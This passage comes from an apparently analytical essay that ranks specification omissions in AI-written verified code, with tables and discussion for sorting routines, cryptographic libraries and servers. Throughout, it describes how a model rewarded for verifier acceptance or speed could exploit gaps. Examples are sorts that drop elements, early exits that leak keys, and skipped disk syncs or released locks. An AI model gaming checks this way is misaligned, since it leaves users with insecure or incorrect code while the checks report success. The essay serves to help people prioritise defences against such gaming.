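| Constant time | Yes, if speed counts | No | A stolen key | Medium |
| Correct behavior with several threads or after a crash | Yes, because locks and disk syncs take time | Rarely | Lost or duplicated payments | High |

The reward a model can gain by exploiting an omission is not enough to show how much the omission matters. An endless loop satisfies any postcondition, so the potential reward for omitting termination is very large, but a single test exposes the loop and several verifiers check for termination by default. Termination is therefore less of a concern when those checks are left on. Violating a constant-time requirement brings a modest reward that depends on the benchmark, but ordinary tests never reveal the timing leak, and replacing a stolen key doesn't protect messages that an attacker has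 already decrypted.

The order also depends on the program:

| | Sorting routine | Cryptographic library | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Part of the postcondition | Constant time | Threads and crashes |
| Second | Limits on time | Part of the postcondition | Limits on external effects |
| Third | Frame | Limits on external effects | Limits on time and memory |
| Near the bottom | Constant time | Termination | Part of the postcondition |

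For a sorting routine, the main danger is a contract that requires the result to be in order but not to contain the same elements as the input. Running time comes next, because rewarding a model only for acceptance favors the algorithm with the easiest proof, which may well be insertion sort. On a million elements in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons, while merge sort makes at most 20 million. Djinnlang's verified Sudoku solvers also differed widely in speed. A benchmark on one large list would easily show whether the routine is too slow. Constant-time execution matters only if the list is secret.

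In a **cryptographic library**, constant time becomes the most important omission. Speed matters a great deal in such code, so a model is likely to face a speed target, and one early exit can expose a key. The check also has to cover the compiled program, since the compiler optimizes too. Wrong formulas rank second because published test vectors catch most of them, as they did with the FrodoKEM encoder. Termination hardly matters, since most loops run a fixed number of times.

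For a **server**, the dangerous optimizations are those that remove waiting. A version that skips the sync after a disk write, or releases a lock between reading a balance and changing it, will do well in a speed test and pass every functional test that doesn't cut the power or hit the wrong interleaving. Closing these gaps by proof takes a lot of work, so it may be more practical to forbid the model to change the code that handles locks and disk writes. Unwanted effects rank second even though they seldom improve performance, because a debugging line that logs tokens is an easy mistake and nobody can take back data that has left the machine. Slow requests rank lower because, although an attacker can exploit them, a restart usually ends the resulting outage. The postcondition ranks low only because users tend to notice and report wrong answers, and it belongs much higher in a server that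 moves money.

Even for a single function, how much an omission matters depends on where the function is used. The early exit in Check is a minor flaw in a login service that locks an account after five wrong guesses, but it becomes the first thing to fix if someone copies the function into a library that compares authentication codes for anyone who connects.
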